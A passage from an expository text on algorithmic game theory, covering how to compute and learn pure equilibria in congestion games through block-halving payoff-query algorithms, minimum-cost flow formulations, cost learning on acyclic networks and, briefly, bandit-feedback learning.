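Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* that all pure equilibria have the same potential in symmetric games where each player uses one resource and costs never fall as more players use a resource. Any method that finds an equilibrium on parallel links therefore also minimizes the potential. Equilibria can differ in potential if players have different sets of links or can use two resources at once. Minimizing the potential is NP-hard in symmetric games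 where players use up to three resources, even with linear costs, and in asymmetric games it is NP-hard with only two.

Because an equilibrium has the lowest potential, its total cost is also bounded. Suppose the costs are polynomials of degree $d$ with nonnegative coefficients. Each link's total cost is then at most $d + 1$ times the sum of the costs of its filled places, so an equilibrium's total cost is at most $d + 1$ times its potential. That potential is no higher than the potential of the cheapest profile, which is no higher than that profile's total cost. An equilibrium therefore costs at most $d + 1$ times the minimum, as Gairing and colleagues show. For the eight players, the bound is twice the minimum, and the worse equilibrium costs 37, against a minimum of 34.

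The simplest way to fill the lowest-cost places is to add players one at a time, each to the lowest-cost place still free. With a priority queue that orders the links by the cost of their next place, this takes on the order of $(n + m) \log m$ steps. The method needs a million rounds for a million players, even if a short formula gives the cost of each link.

### From large blocks to small ones

Gairing and colleagues avoid handling the players one by one. Their algorithm starts from any distribution of the players and goes through the block sizes $n$, $n/2$, $n/4$ and so on down to 1, rounded up where necessary. At each size $\delta$:

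1. Find the link that would be cheapest after receiving $\delta$ more players.
2. Among the links with at least $\delta$ players, find the one with the highest cost.
3. If the players on the second link would pay less on the first, move $\delta$ of them there and repeat. Otherwise go on to the next size.

The last step uses blocks of size 1, which is the ordinary test for an equilibrium, so the result is correct. Using larger blocks first makes the algorithm faster. Its running time is of order $m \log n \log m$, which is faster than adding players one at a time when there are many more players than links. The journal version, Gairing, Lücking and colleagues (2008), gives the same bound.

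The places also show what happens at each size. When players move in blocks of $\delta$, only every $\delta$-th column of the cost table matters. In the eight-player game the columns for blocks of four are:

| Load | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Link 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Link 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Link 3 | 7 | 11 |

With two blocks of four, the two smallest entries are 4 and 7, so one block goes on link 1 and the other on link 3. With blocks of two, the columns are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the four smallest entries are 2 and 4 on link 1, 4 on link 2 and 5 on link 3. This gives the loads (4,2,2). Halving the block size adds the columns in between, and the assignment found with the larger blocks is nearly right.

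The same algorithm can find the lowest total cost. The $x$-th player on a link adds $x f(x) - (x-1) f(x-1)$ to the total, so Gairing and colleagues run the algorithm with these amounts as the costs, provided the amounts never fall as $x$ rises. For the eight players, the amounts are 1, 3, 5, 7, … on link 1; 2, 6, 10, … on link 2; and 4, 6, 8, … on link 3. The eight smallest are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7, which add up to 34 and again give (4,2,2).

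In operations research, filling the lowest-cost places is called the simple resource allocation problem, in which a fixed number of units must be divided among several activities with rising marginal costs. *Separable Convex Resource Allocation Problem with L1-Distance Constraint* (Minamikawa and Shioura, 2019) describes a related scaling algorithm for this problem. The algorithm assigns players in lots, each to the link whose next single place has the lowest cost. It then takes back the last lot from every link, halves the lot size and assigns the remaining players in the same way.

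With eight players and blocks of two, the blocks go to links 1, 2, 1 and 3, which gives (4,2,2). Removing one block from each link leaves (2,0,0), and the remaining six players then choose one by one. Frederickson and Johnson's algorithm, the fastest known, takes on the order of $m \log(n/m)$ steps, which is the best possible in a standard model of computation. *Lower and Upper Bounds for the Allocation Problem and Other Nonlinear Optimization* proves that no algorithm's running time can depend only on the number of activities (here, links), so the running time must also depend on the number of players, even when the costs are known.

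### Why a link gains at most one block

A profile is a block equilibrium for size $\delta$ if no block of $\delta$ players can gain by moving together. For all links $i$ and $j$ where link $i$ has at least $\delta$ players,

$$f_i(n_i) \le f_j(n_j + \delta)$$

Fearnley and colleagues call this a $\delta$-equilibrium. We assume for now that $n$ is a power of two, so every load is a multiple of the block size.

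Suppose a profile is a block equilibrium for size $2\delta$, and each block now splits into two blocks of $\delta$. To restore equilibrium at the new size, some blocks have to move. The first one to reach link $j$ pays $f_j(n_j + \delta)$, a load that the old condition did not cover, so it may well gain. A second one would bring the load to $n_j + 2\delta$. By the old condition,

$$f_j(n_j + 2\delta) \ge f_i(n_i)$$

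for every link $i$ that has any players. The second block would thus pay at least as much as any player in the game paid before the round began. Departures can only lower the cost of the links that blocks leave, so nobody ever has a reason to be the second arrival.

Each link therefore gains at most one block in a round. At least one link must lose blocks for others to gain them, so at most $m - 1$ blocks move in a round. With 1,048,576 players on ten links, there are 20 halvings and at most 180 block moves in total.

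### How many blocks move

An algorithm that knows the costs can move the blocks one after another. With payoff queries, it is better to first work out $q$, the number of blocks that will move.

List the costs of the placed blocks from the most expensive down, $a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots$. The top block on link $i$ counts as $f_i(n_i)$, the one below it as $f_i(n_i - \delta)$, which is what it would pay if the top block left, and so on. List the free places for blocks from the cheapest up, $b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots$. Then

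$$q = \text{the largest number with } a_q > b_q$$

Here $q$ is the largest number for which at least $q$ placed blocks cost more than the $q$-th cheapest free place. The algorithm moves the $q$ most expensive blocks to the $q$ cheapest free places.

No link both loses and gains a block, because its next free place costs at least as much as its top block. To see that the result is a block equilibrium, compare what is now filled with what is now free. The filled places cost at most $a_{q+1}$ or $b_q$, whichever is larger. The free ones cost at least $a_q$ or $b_{q+1}$, whichever is smaller. Four comparisons settle it:

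- $a_{q+1} \le a_q$ and $b_q \le b_{q+1}$, because the lists are sorted.
- $b_q < a_q$, by the choice of $q$.
- $a_{q+1} \le b_{q+1}$, because $q$ is the largest such number.

Here is the whole calculation for the eight players, who start on link 1 because $f_1(8) = 8$ is less than $f_2(8) = 16$ and $f_3(8) = 11$:

| Block size | Loads before | Placed blocks | Free places | $q$ | Loads after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
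| 4 | (8,0,0) | 8, 4 | 7 (link 3), 8 (link 2) | 1 | (4,0,4) |
| 2 | (4,0,4) | 7, 5, 4, 2 | 4 (link 2), 6 (link 1), 9 (link 3) | 1 | (4,2,2) |
| 1 | (4,2,2) | 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 5 (link 1), 6 (links 2 and 3) | 0 | (4,2,2) |

In the first round, the highest block cost is 8 and the lowest place cost is 7, so one block moves. The second-highest block cost is 4 and the second-lowest place cost is 8, so no other block moves. In the last round, the highest player cost is 5 and the lowest cost of a free place is also 5, so (4,2,2) stays unchanged and is an equilibrium for single players.

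To find $q$ with queries, the algorithm uses one binary search inside another:

1. One over-query with $\delta$ extra players on every link gives the cost of the first free place on each. No link gains more than one block, so these are the only places that matter.
2. The outer search guesses $q$ between 0 and $m - 1$ and looks up $b_q$ in the sorted list.
3. The inner search counts the placed blocks that cost more than $b_q$. On each link the cost falls, or stays the same, as blocks leave, so a binary search finds how many would have to go before the cost is no higher than $b_q$. One under-query tests a load on every link at once, so the search runs on all the links in parallel.
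4. If the count is at least $q$, the true number is $q$ or more. If not, it is smaller.

Both searches take about $\log_2 m$ steps, so a round takes about $\log_2^2 m$ under-queries and one over-query.

Fearnley and colleagues use the same two searches but a different test, in both their 2014 preprint and the 2015 journal article. They accept a guess $q$ if exactly $q$ blocks cost more than the $(q+1)$-th cheapest place. No guess passes this test in the first round of the eight-player game. For $q = 0$, the cheapest place costs 7, and one block costs more. For $q = 1$, the second-cheapest place costs 8, and no block costs more. No block costs more for larger $q$ either.

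The test is wrong because it checks the first place left over instead of the last place taken. It works only if the last block to move would also have gained at the delay of the next place. In the first round that delay is 8, the same as the block already has, so the block would not gain. Using the largest $q$ with $a_q > b_q$ fixes the algorithm without changing its queries, so the query bound still holds.

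When there are few links, the algorithm can save queries by skipping the inner search. At most $m - 1$ blocks move, so it could look up the top $m - 1$ blocks on every link instead. This takes $m - 1$ queries, the first at the current loads, the next with one block fewer on each link, and so on. With ten links, that is 9 queries per round, against 16 for two nested searches of four steps each. With a thousand links, the nested searches take fewer queries, 100 against 999.

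### The bound on the number of queries

There are $\log_2 n$ halvings, so plain halving takes on the order of $\log n \cdot \log^2 m$ under-queries. Fearnley and colleagues make one improvement to this method and then address two complications.

**More pieces.** Splitting each block into $k$ pieces, where $k$ is about $\log m$, reduces the number of rounds from $\log n$ to $\log n / \log k$, which is about $\log n / \log \log m$. A link can now gain several pieces, so the algorithm needs up to $2k$ over-queries per round to learn the costs of the free places. Up to $km$ pieces may move. The two searches then take on the order of $\log^2(km)$ queries, which is still of order $\log^2 m$. The total is of order

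$$\log n \cdot \frac{\log^2 m}{\log \log m}$$

The saving is small in practice. With a million links, splitting into 20 pieces cuts the number of rounds by a factor of about 4.3, but each round needs longer searches and about 40 over-queries, so the number of queries falls by less than a factor of three.

If $n$ isn't a power of $k$, the players may not divide evenly into blocks. Any leftover players stay on the link where everybody started, which Fearnley and colleagues call the special link. It is the only link whose load need not be a multiple of the block size. If the special link has fewer players than one block, the condition for a block equilibrium does not apply to them, so they may be on a link whose cost is too high. When the blocks split, these players form new blocks that may also move, so the algorithm allows for up to $2k$ arrivals on each link instead of $k$.

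**Over-queries.** The algorithm has to split these into ordinary queries, fewer than $1 + 2Q/n$ for $Q$ players. In a round of halving with new block size $\delta$, the over-query has $n + m\delta$ players, so it takes fewer than

$$3 + \frac{2m\delta}{n}$$

queries. The block size halves every time, so the second term adds up to less than $2m$ over all the rounds. The very first over-query, with all $n$ players on each link, takes $m$ normal queries. With plain halving, the over-queries together therefore cost on the order of $\log n + m$.

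Splitting into $k$ pieces from the start would take more queries, about $m \log m$, because the first rounds would have to try about $k$ different large loads on each link. Fearnley and colleagues therefore halve the blocks until they contain about $n/m$ players, and only then switch to $k$ pieces. The halving stage has about $\log m$ rounds, and its searches take about $\log^3 m$ queries, which grows more slowly than $m$. In the second stage, one block for each of the $m$ links adds up to no more players than the game has, so even an over-query with several extra blocks on each link can be split into a few queries.

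With these changes, the algorithm of Fearnley and colleagues needs only normal queries to find a pure equilibrium, and their number is at most a constant times

$$m + \frac{(\log m)^2 \cdot \log n}{\log \log m}$$

For a fixed number of links this grows like $\log n$, as the lower bound does.

The constants are moderate as well. For 1,048,576 players on ten links, plain halving with the two nested searches needs fewer than 730 normal queries:

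| Part of the algorithm | Normal queries |
|---|---|
| First over-query | 10 |
| Over-queries in 20 rounds | Fewer than 80 |
| 16 under-queries in each of 20 rounds, at two normal queries each | At most 640 |

Looking up the top nine blocks directly instead brings the total below 430, while the lower bound is about 30. If all ten links had the same rising cost function, best-response dynamics starting with every player on one link would take about 944,000 moves.

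### The same costs with 1,024 players

With 1,024 players and the three cost functions of the running example, the game has one equilibrium, up to renaming the players. At a cost of at most 411 per player, link 1 can hold up to 411 players, link 2 up to 205 and link 3 up to 408. These numbers add up to 1,024, so the equilibrium loads are (411,205,408).

If all $1{,}024$ players start on link 1, then $1{,}024 - 411 = 613$ of them have to leave it, which takes at least 613 single-player moves. Best responses take exactly 613, because each mover goes from link 1 to the better of the other two links, and nobody who has left link 1 can gain by moving again.

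The block method takes ten halvings:

| Block size | Block that moves | Loads |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | – | (1024,0,0) |
| 512 | Link 1 to link 3 | (512,0,512) |
| 256 | Link 3 to link 2 | (512,256,256) |
| 128 | Link 1 to link 3 | (384,256,384) |
| 64 | Link 2 to link 1 | (448,192,384) |
| 32 | Link 1 to link 3 | (416,192,416) |
| 16 | Link 3 to link 2 | (416,208,400) |
| 8 | Link 1 to link 3 | (408,208,408) |
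| 4 | Link 2 to link 1 | (412,204,408) |
| 2 | None | (412,204,408) |
| 1 | Link 1 to link 2 | (411,205,408) |

At block sizes 128 and 8, the top blocks on links 1 and 2 have equal cost, so either could have moved. Nine blocks move, while the proof's upper bound is 20.

The block method makes more individual moves than best responses do. Its nine blocks contain 1,021 players in total, against 613 single moves, because it repeatedly sends too many players and then takes some back. An algorithm can query any profile, so the extra moves are no disadvantage. With direct lookup of the top two blocks on each link, the block method needs fewer than 70 normal queries. An algorithm that follows the best responses needs at least 614, because it uses the cost of link 1 at every load from 1,024 down to 411, and each query gives the cost at only one of these loads.

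The advantage depends on the number of players. For eight players, the block method takes nine normal queries:

- (8,0,0), (0,8,0) and (0,0,8) to choose the starting link
- (0,4,4) for the round with blocks of four
- (6,2,0), (2,0,6) and (4,2,2) for blocks of two
- (5,3,0) and (5,0,3) for single players

Following the best responses took six. Trying every link at large loads is not worthwhile when a player only has to make enough comparisons for a few moves.

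### Why costs must not fall with load

The proof that a link gains at most one block assumes that a link never becomes more costly for its remaining users when others leave. Suppose four players choose between two links. Link $A$ has a fixed fee of 8 that its users share, so it costs 2 each for four users and 4 each for two. Link $B$ costs 1 each for two users and 3 each for four. As a single block, the four players start on $A$, where they pay 2 each instead of 3. After the block splits into pairs, one pair moves to $B$ and pays 1 each. The other pair then pays 4 each on $A$, so it also moves to $B$, for 3 each, and $B$ has gained two blocks.

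The searches would also fail. To count the blocks that cost more than $b_q$, the algorithm relies on the rule that if the top block on a link costs at most $b_q$, so do all the blocks below it. If costs can fall with load, a lower block may cost more than the top one, and the algorithm would have to check each block.

The description of equilibria as the cheapest places also fails when costs fall with load. Suppose two players choose between a link with a fee of 2 and a link with a fee of 3, and the users of a link split its fee equally. If both choose the first link, each pays 1 and the potential is $2 + 1 = 3$. If both choose the second, each pays 1.50 and the potential is $3 + 1.5 = 4.5$. This is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched would pay 2. Bilò and colleagues point out that their result about equal potentials does not extend to such costs. Adding players one at a time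 can also fail, because a player who chose early may want to switch once others have made another link cheaper.

### What the method gives up as a model of behaviour

Best-response dynamics describes, at least roughly, how people might behave without a coordinator. Fearnley and colleagues contrast it with their own setting, in which a central algorithm can try any profile, regardless of the players' interests.

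The intermediate profiles would not last if players could move individually. At (4,0,4), each player on link 3 has a cost of 7 and could have link 2 alone at a cost of 2. The profile is stable only against moves by blocks of four. Someone has to keep the players in their blocks until the last round and persuade them to take part in the trials. One of the nine queries for the eight players puts them all on link 2, where each has a cost of 16. The total is 128, almost four times the total at (4,2,2). A simulator only computes these costs, but drivers on a road would bear them.

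The Rosenthal potential doesn't govern the method either. Suppose link 1 costs nothing for up to seven users and 2 each for eight, and link 2 costs 1 each for up to four users and 3 each for more. Eight players start on link 1, which is the cheaper link for all of them together. The block method then does the following:

| Block size | Loads | Rosenthal potential |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | (8,0) | 2 |
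| 4 | (4,4) | 4 |
| 2 | (6,2) | 2 |
| 1 | (7,1) | 1 |

The first move doubles the potential. Each of the four movers saves 1, but only because they leave together. If they left one at a time, the first would save 1, and each of the other three would see their cost rise from 0 to 1. A single best response would have gone directly from (8,0) to (7,1), while the method moves four players to the second link and then moves three back.

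A separate potential for each block size does fall. It is the sum of the costs of every $\delta$-th filled place. For blocks of four, the first move lowers it from $0 + 2 = 2$ to $0 + 1 = 1$. This is the Rosenthal potential of a game in which each block is a single player, so block moves of a given size must stop for the usual reason. However, it gives no information about individual players until the blocks reach size 1.

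Every equilibrium fills the $n$ places with the lowest delay, so best responses and block moves lead to the same loads unless the $n$th and $(n+1)$th lowest delays are equal. They are equal in the eight-player game, where the block method ends at (4,2,2) and best responses from the same start end at (5,2,1).

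## Learning the costs of a network and solving it as a flow problem

On parallel links, players at an equilibrium fill the lowest-cost places in the cost table. On a larger network, each player needs a place on every edge of a connected route, so players can't choose places freely. Fabrikant and colleagues handled this by treating the players as a flow. If the costs are unknown, an algorithm can first learn them from queries and then solve the same flow problem.

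### An equilibrium as a cheapest flow

A minimum-cost flow problem asks for the cheapest way to send a given amount from one node of a network to another, when every edge has a limited capacity and a price per unit. Suppose $n$ players share an origin and a destination, and costs never fall with load. The method then has three steps:

1. Replace each edge $e$ by $n$ parallel copies with room for one player each, and price them at $f_e(1), f_e(2), \dots, f_e(n)$.
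2. Find a cheapest flow of $n$ units from the origin to the destination.
3. Split the flow into $n$ routes and give one to each player.

The minimum-cost way to send $k$ units across an edge $e$ is to use its first $k$ copies, which costs $f_e(1) + \dots + f_e(k)$ in total. This is what the edge adds to the Rosenthal potential at load $k$, so a minimum-cost flow gives a profile with the lowest potential, which is always an equilibrium. Because all the capacities are whole numbers, some minimum-cost flow uses only whole units, and standard algorithms find one in polynomial time.

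In the eight-player game, the 24 copies correspond to the entries in the cost table, so the minimum-cost flow uses the eight lowest-cost entries, which sum to 25. Two entries tie at a cost of 5, so both equilibria, (5,2,1) and (4,2,2), are minimum-cost flows.

On a real network, picking cheap copies is not enough. Take again the three players who travel from $S$ to $T$, where the edges cost the following at loads 1, 2 and 3:

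- $S \to X$: 2, 3, 5
- $S \to Y$: 4, 6, 7
- $X \to Y$: 1, 2, 8
- $X \to T$: 2, 3, 6
- $Y \to T$: 1, 5, 6

A common flow algorithm sends one unit at a time along the cheapest route still available:

1. The first unit takes $SXYT$ for $2 + 1 + 1 = 4$. ($SXT$ would cost the same.)
2. The second takes $SXT$, using the second copy of $S \to X$, for $3 + 2 = 5$.
3. For the third, the cheapest unused route is $SXT$ again, at $5 + 3 = 8$. But the algorithm may also cancel earlier flow. The third unit goes from $S$ to $Y$ for 4 and takes over the first unit's copy of $Y \to T$. The first unit then has to go from $X$ straight to $T$, which costs 3 and saves the 1 it paid for $X \to Y$. The third unit adds only $4 + 3 - 1 = 6$.

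The result is two players on $SXT$ and one on $SYT$, with potential $4 + 5 + 6 = 15$, the lowest possible. Without the cancellation, the potential would be 17, and the player on $SXYT$ could lower its cost from 7 to 5 by switching to $SYT$. So adding players one at a time, which works on parallel links, can miss the equilibrium on a network.

The flow algorithm needs $n$ shortest-path computations, one per unit, on games where best-response dynamics can take exponentially many moves. Fabrikant and colleagues also use it to approximate equilibria of continuously divisible traffic if the cost functions are smooth enough.

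The cost of the copies must not decrease with load. Suppose users of a link split a fee of 2, so that one user pays 2 and two users pay 1 each. The copies would then cost 2 and 1, and a single unit of flow would take the copy that costs 1, although a lone user pays 2.

### Other games whose potential an algorithm can minimize

The flow method also works when players share an origin but have different destinations, as Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking showed. One can connect each destination to a new common endpoint by a zero-cost edge whose capacity is the number of players going to that destination. Each route the flow uses to reach a destination can then be assigned to any player going there.

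This fails when the origins differ too. Suppose player 1 travels from $A$ to $B$ and player 2 from $C$ to $D$. A flow with one unit leaving $A$ and $C$ and one unit entering $B$ and $D$ might connect $A$ to $D$ and $C$ to $B$, and neither player can use either route. (Finding any pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in these networks.)

*Totally Unimodular Congestion Games* (Del Pia, Ferris and Michini, 2016) extends the flow idea to games without a network. A strategy is a list of zeros and ones, one entry for each resource, that satisfies a system of linear inequalities. The system's coefficient matrix must be totally unimodular, meaning that every square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. A linear program with such a matrix and whole-number limits always has an optimal solution in whole numbers. Routes through a network fit this description, and so do the weekly schedules of taxi drivers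 who may work at most one of the three shifts each day and must work at least five shifts a week. Each shift is a resource, and a driver earns less from it when more drivers work it.

If all players have the same set of strategies, the algorithm has two phases. The first uses a linear program, again with $n$ copies of each resource, to find the loads with the lowest potential. The second assigns strategies one player at a time. The first player must use every resource with load $n$ and no resource with load 0, and the remaining loads must allow the other $n - 1$ players to satisfy their own constraints. Total unimodularity guarantees that such a strategy exists, and a second linear program finds one.

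Kleer and Schäfer (2020), in *Computation and efficiency of potential function minimizers of combinatorial congestion games*, identified two properties that make the first phase work and guarantee that a split exists. Summing all the players' inequalities gives constraints on the loads instead of on single strategies.

- Every whole-number list of loads that satisfies the summed inequalities must split into valid strategies, one for each player.
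- The linear program over these loads must keep its whole-number solutions when one caps individual loads at whole numbers.

A network with different origins and destinations has the second property but not the first, since the loads on $A \to D$ and $C \to B$ pass the summed test but don't split. Matroid games have both properties, even if every player has a different matroid. So do games in which every player builds a directed spanning tree outwards from the same root. The two properties don't provide a fast way to do the splitting, so Kleer and Schäfer check this for each class separately.

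In matroid games, best responses reach an equilibrium quickly, but it may not have the lowest potential. In an example by Bilò and colleagues, two players each choose any two of four resources, which cost $k$, $4k$, $2k$ and $2k$ at load $k$. One equilibrium puts player 1 on the first two resources and player 2 on the last two, with potential $1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 9$. In another, both players use the first resource and each uses a different one of the last two, with potential $1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7$. Best-response play that starts at the first equilibrium stays there, while the method of Kleer and Schäfer finds the second.

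Minimizing the potential also limits the total cost. Kleer and Schäfer prove that, in games with these two properties, the total cost of the profile with the lowest potential is at most 4/3 of the minimum if every cost has the form $ax + b$ with nonnegative $a$ and $b$. For quadratic costs the factor is about 1.63. Dimitris Fotakis had proved this for symmetric networks. Endriss's ten travellers reach the limit of 4/3 when they all take the variable route, which minimizes the potential.

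Bilò and colleagues ask a different question, namely how many resources a player can use at once. With $m$ resources and costs that never fall with load, the answers are:

| | One resource | Up to two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same strategies for all players | About $nm$ steps | About $n^3m^3$ steps | NP-hard |
| Different strategies | About $n^3m^3$ steps | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Minimizing the potential becomes NP-hard when solutions consist of triples instead of pairs. If players have different strategies and use one resource each, the task is to pair every player with a place in the cost table at the lowest total cost. If they have the same strategies and use two resources each, the players are interchangeable, and the task is to pair places with places. Both are matching problems, which have fast algorithms. With one more resource per player, a solution consists of triples,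 either a player with two places or three places together. Matching in triples is NP-complete, and Bilò and colleagues turn such problems into games where each resource has cost $k$ at load $k$. In the symmetric case, for example, there are $3q$ resources, and $q$ players each choose a set of three from a list. The potential can be as low as $3q$ only if no two players share a resource, which requires the list to contain $q$ sets that cover every resource exactly once.

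These results concern the lowest potential, but a game may have another equilibrium that is easier to find. Bilò and colleagues leave open how hard finding an equilibrium is when players use two resources from different lists or three from a common one. They also show that, when costs are polynomials with nonnegative coefficients, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the lowest potential within a factor of 1.5 for linear costs, about 2.8 for quadratic costs and 6.75 for cubic costs, and that no such algorithm can do better unless P = NP. The resulting profile need not be an equilibrium, or even close to one.

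When costs fall with load and all players have the same strategy set, some profile with the lowest potential has everyone using the same strategy, so trying each strategy once is enough to find one. If the players' strategy sets differ, minimizing the potential under such costs is NP-hard, even when each player picks one of two resources and all resources have the same cost function.

### Costs that queries cannot separate

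Fearnley and colleagues study symmetric games with unknown costs on directed acyclic networks, where no route can return to a node it has left. Their algorithm is given the network and the number of players, learns the costs through payoff queries, and then runs the flow algorithm.

A query returns each player's cost for a whole route, which doesn't always reveal the cost of each edge. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are consecutive edges, and every route that uses one also uses the other. If a lone player's cost for the pair is 3, the costs of $a$ and $b$ might be 1 and 2, or 0 and 3. Both edges have the same users in every profile, so queries can't distinguish these cases.

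For the same reason, it doesn't matter which case is true. Fearnley and colleagues call two sets of costs equivalent if every player has the same cost under both in every strategy profile. Equivalent costs have the same improvement moves and the same equilibria, so an algorithm only has to find costs equivalent to the true ones. The algorithm begins by merging every pair of edges like $a$ and $b$ into a single edge that carries both costs.

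Merging doesn't remove all the ambiguity in the edge costs. Suppose two parallel edges lead from the origin to a middle node, and two more lead from there to the destination. If each of the four routes has cost 1 for a lone player, the first two edges might have cost 1 and the last two 0, or the reverse. More generally, at any node between the origin and the destination, one can subtract a constant from the cost of every incoming edge and add it to the cost of every outgoing edge. This leaves the cost of every route unchanged, because a route through the node uses exactly one of each. The algorithm therefore sets the lowest one-player cost among the edges into each such node to zero.

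### From one player to $n$ players

The algorithm goes through the nodes in topological order, so when it reaches a node it already knows the costs of all edges into earlier nodes. It does this first for one player, then for two, and so on up to $n$.

In the three-player network the order is $S$, $X$, $Y$, $T$, and the round with one player goes as follows:

- **Node X.** Only $S \to X$ leads here, so it gets cost 0.
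- **Node Y.** A lone player pays 5 on $SYT$ and 4 on $SXYT$. Both routes end with $Y \to T$, and $S \to X$ counts as free, so $S \to Y$ costs 1 more than $X \to Y$. The algorithm sets $X \to Y$ to 0 and $S \to Y$ to 1.
- **Node T.** No edges lead out of the destination, so there is nothing left to shift. $SXT$ costs 4, all of which falls on $X \to T$. $SYT$ costs 5, of which $S \to Y$ accounts for 1, so $Y \to T$ costs 4.

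Next, the algorithm finds the cost of each edge for $i + 1$ players. To measure an edge into node $k$, it sends all $i + 1$ players to $k$ across this edge. From $k$, one player continues alone and the other $i$ take a different route, because the costs of the later edges for $i + 1$ players are still unknown. The algorithm then subtracts the costs of the other edges on the lone player's path from that player's total cost, which leaves the cost of the edge into $k$. The earlier edges were already measured at load $i + 1$ in this round, and the later edges were measured with one player in the first round.

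Some edges may lie on every route from $k$ to the destination, and Fearnley and colleagues call these bridges. All $i + 1$ players must cross them, so the algorithm measures the bridges first, starting with the one nearest the destination. For each bridge, it sends $i$ players through $k$ and one player by another route, so that the first edge they share after $k$ is the bridge. Such a route exists because, if every route to the bridge passed through the previous bridge, the two edges would always occur together and the algorithm would have merged them. After the bridge, the lone player separates from the others again, except on later bridges, whose costs are already known.

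In the three-player network, $Y \to T$ is a bridge for node $Y$. The round with two players takes five queries:

| Edge | Routes of the two players | First player pays | Known part | Cost at load 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S \to X$ | $SXT$ and $SXYT$ | 5 | 4 for $X \to T$ | 1 |
| $Y \to T$ | $SXYT$ and $SYT$ | 8 | 0 for $S \to X$ and $X \to Y$ | 8 |
| $S \to Y$ | Both $SYT$ | 11 | 8 for $Y \to T$ | 3 |
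| $X \to Y$ | Both $SXYT$ | 10 | 1 for $S \to X$, 8 for $Y \to T$ | 1 |
| $X \to T$ | Both $SXT$ | 6 | 1 for $S \to X$ | 5 |

After a third round, the algorithm has a complete table, which differs from the true one on every edge:

| Edge | True costs | Learned costs |
|---|---|---|
| $S \to X$ | 2, 3, 5 | 0, 1, 3 |
| $S \to Y$ | 4, 6, 7 | 1, 3, 4 |
| $X \to Y$ | 1, 2, 8 | 0, 1, 7 |
| $X \to T$ | 2, 3, 6 | 4, 5, 8 |
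| $Y \to T$ | 1, 5, 6 | 4, 8, 9 |

The algorithm has in effect shifted a cost of 2 through $X$ and a cost of 3 through $Y$, which leaves the total for every route unchanged. For example, with two players on $SXT$ and one on $SYT$, the learned costs are 6, 6 and 5, the same as the true ones, and the potential is again 15. Each edge's costs all shift by the same amount, so the learned costs never fall with load and the flow algorithm can use them.

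### How many queries this takes

In each round, the algorithm spends one query on each edge, and it doesn't measure a bridge a second time when it comes to the node that the bridge leads into. With $|E|$ edges and $n$ rounds, it therefore finds an equilibrium with at most

$$n \cdot |E|$$

queries. All rounds but the last leave some players out, so the algorithm relies on under-queries.

With few players on a small network, this saves no queries. The three players have 27 profiles, but only 10 distributions over the three routes if we ignore which player takes which route, and the bound is 15 queries. With 100 players on the same network, there are 5,151 distributions and the bound is 500. The saving is much larger when a network has many routes. A network of ten consecutive stages, each with two parallel edges, has 20 edges but 1,024 routes. Eight players on it have $2^{80}$ profiles, about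 $10^{24}$, and the algorithm needs at most 160 queries.

Unlike the block-moving method for parallel links, this algorithm learns the entire cost table, up to equivalence. For 1,048,576 players on ten parallel links, its bound is over ten million queries, compared with fewer than 730 for the block-moving method.

A counting argument gives the same bound for every congestion game in which the algorithm knows which resources each strategy contains, whatever the players' origins and destinations. A player's cost in a given profile is a sum of entries of the cost table, and the algorithm knows which entries. Each query therefore returns linear equations in at most $n \cdot |E|$ unknowns. If the algorithm queries only profiles whose costs don't already follow from earlier answers, each query adds at least one independent equation, so after at most $n \cdot |E|$ queries it can work out every player's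 cost in every profile. This method doesn't need under-queries, but unlike the algorithm of Fearnley and colleagues on acyclic networks, it gives no quick way to find the next useful query among exponentially many profiles.

### What remains open

Fearnley and colleagues left open whether a number of queries sublinear in $n$ is enough on acyclic networks, and Goldberg repeated the question in the later survey. Parallel links are a special case of these networks, so the lower bound of $\log_2 n$ for two links still applies, leaving a gap between $\log n$ and $n$.

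Fewer queries may be enough, because the algorithm subtracts only costs at load 1 and at load $i + 1$ to measure costs at load $i + 1$. After the first round, it could find every edge's cost at load 500 with $|E|$ queries, without learning the costs at loads 2 to 499. A flow algorithm that moved players in blocks and halved the blocks, as on parallel links, might need the costs at only a few loads per round. Someone would still have to prove that few blocks move at each halving when a block's route crosses many edges.

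Fearnley and colleagues ask for any nontrivial bounds for games with different origins and destinations, and for games without a network. Learning the costs would not be enough to find an equilibrium efficiently in these games, because even a mixed equilibrium is hard to compute from the costs, as Anagnostides and colleagues showed for networks.

An algorithm can also query the players' behaviour instead of their costs. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (2014) studies a planner who wants traffic to settle into a chosen pattern. The planner sets tolls on the edges, observes the resulting equilibrium, and adjusts the tolls. In a second version, the planner directs a limited share of the traffic instead of setting tolls. The paper counts the trials the planner needs, and gives algorithms that need substantially fewer when costs are linear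 in the flow and the network either has one origin and destination or is series-parallel with several. A trial is more demanding than a payoff query, because the traffic has to reach an equilibrium before the planner learns anything.

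## Learning an equilibrium from noisy costs during play

A payoff query returns the exact costs for any assignment of players the algorithm chooses. Drivers learning their way around a city see only the travel times of the roads they took, those times vary from day to day even at the same load, and everyone else is learning at the same time. In the model, the players repeat the game for $T$ rounds. In each round, using resource $e$ at load $k$ costs a random amount between 0 and 1 with mean $f_e(k)$.

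Two versions of the model differ in what players see afterwards. Under semi-bandit feedback, each player sees the cost of every resource they used, like a driver who times each road. Under bandit feedback, they see only their total cost, like a driver who times the whole trip. *Totoro+* (2026), which describes a system for training machine-learning models across many small devices, uses bandit feedback because the delay of each component is usually unavailable in practice.

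Cui, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback*, measure progress by Nash regret. If the players use the mixed profile $\pi^t$ in round $t$, it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i \left( c_i(\pi^t) - \min_{s \in S_i} c_i(s, \pi^t_{-i}) \right)$$

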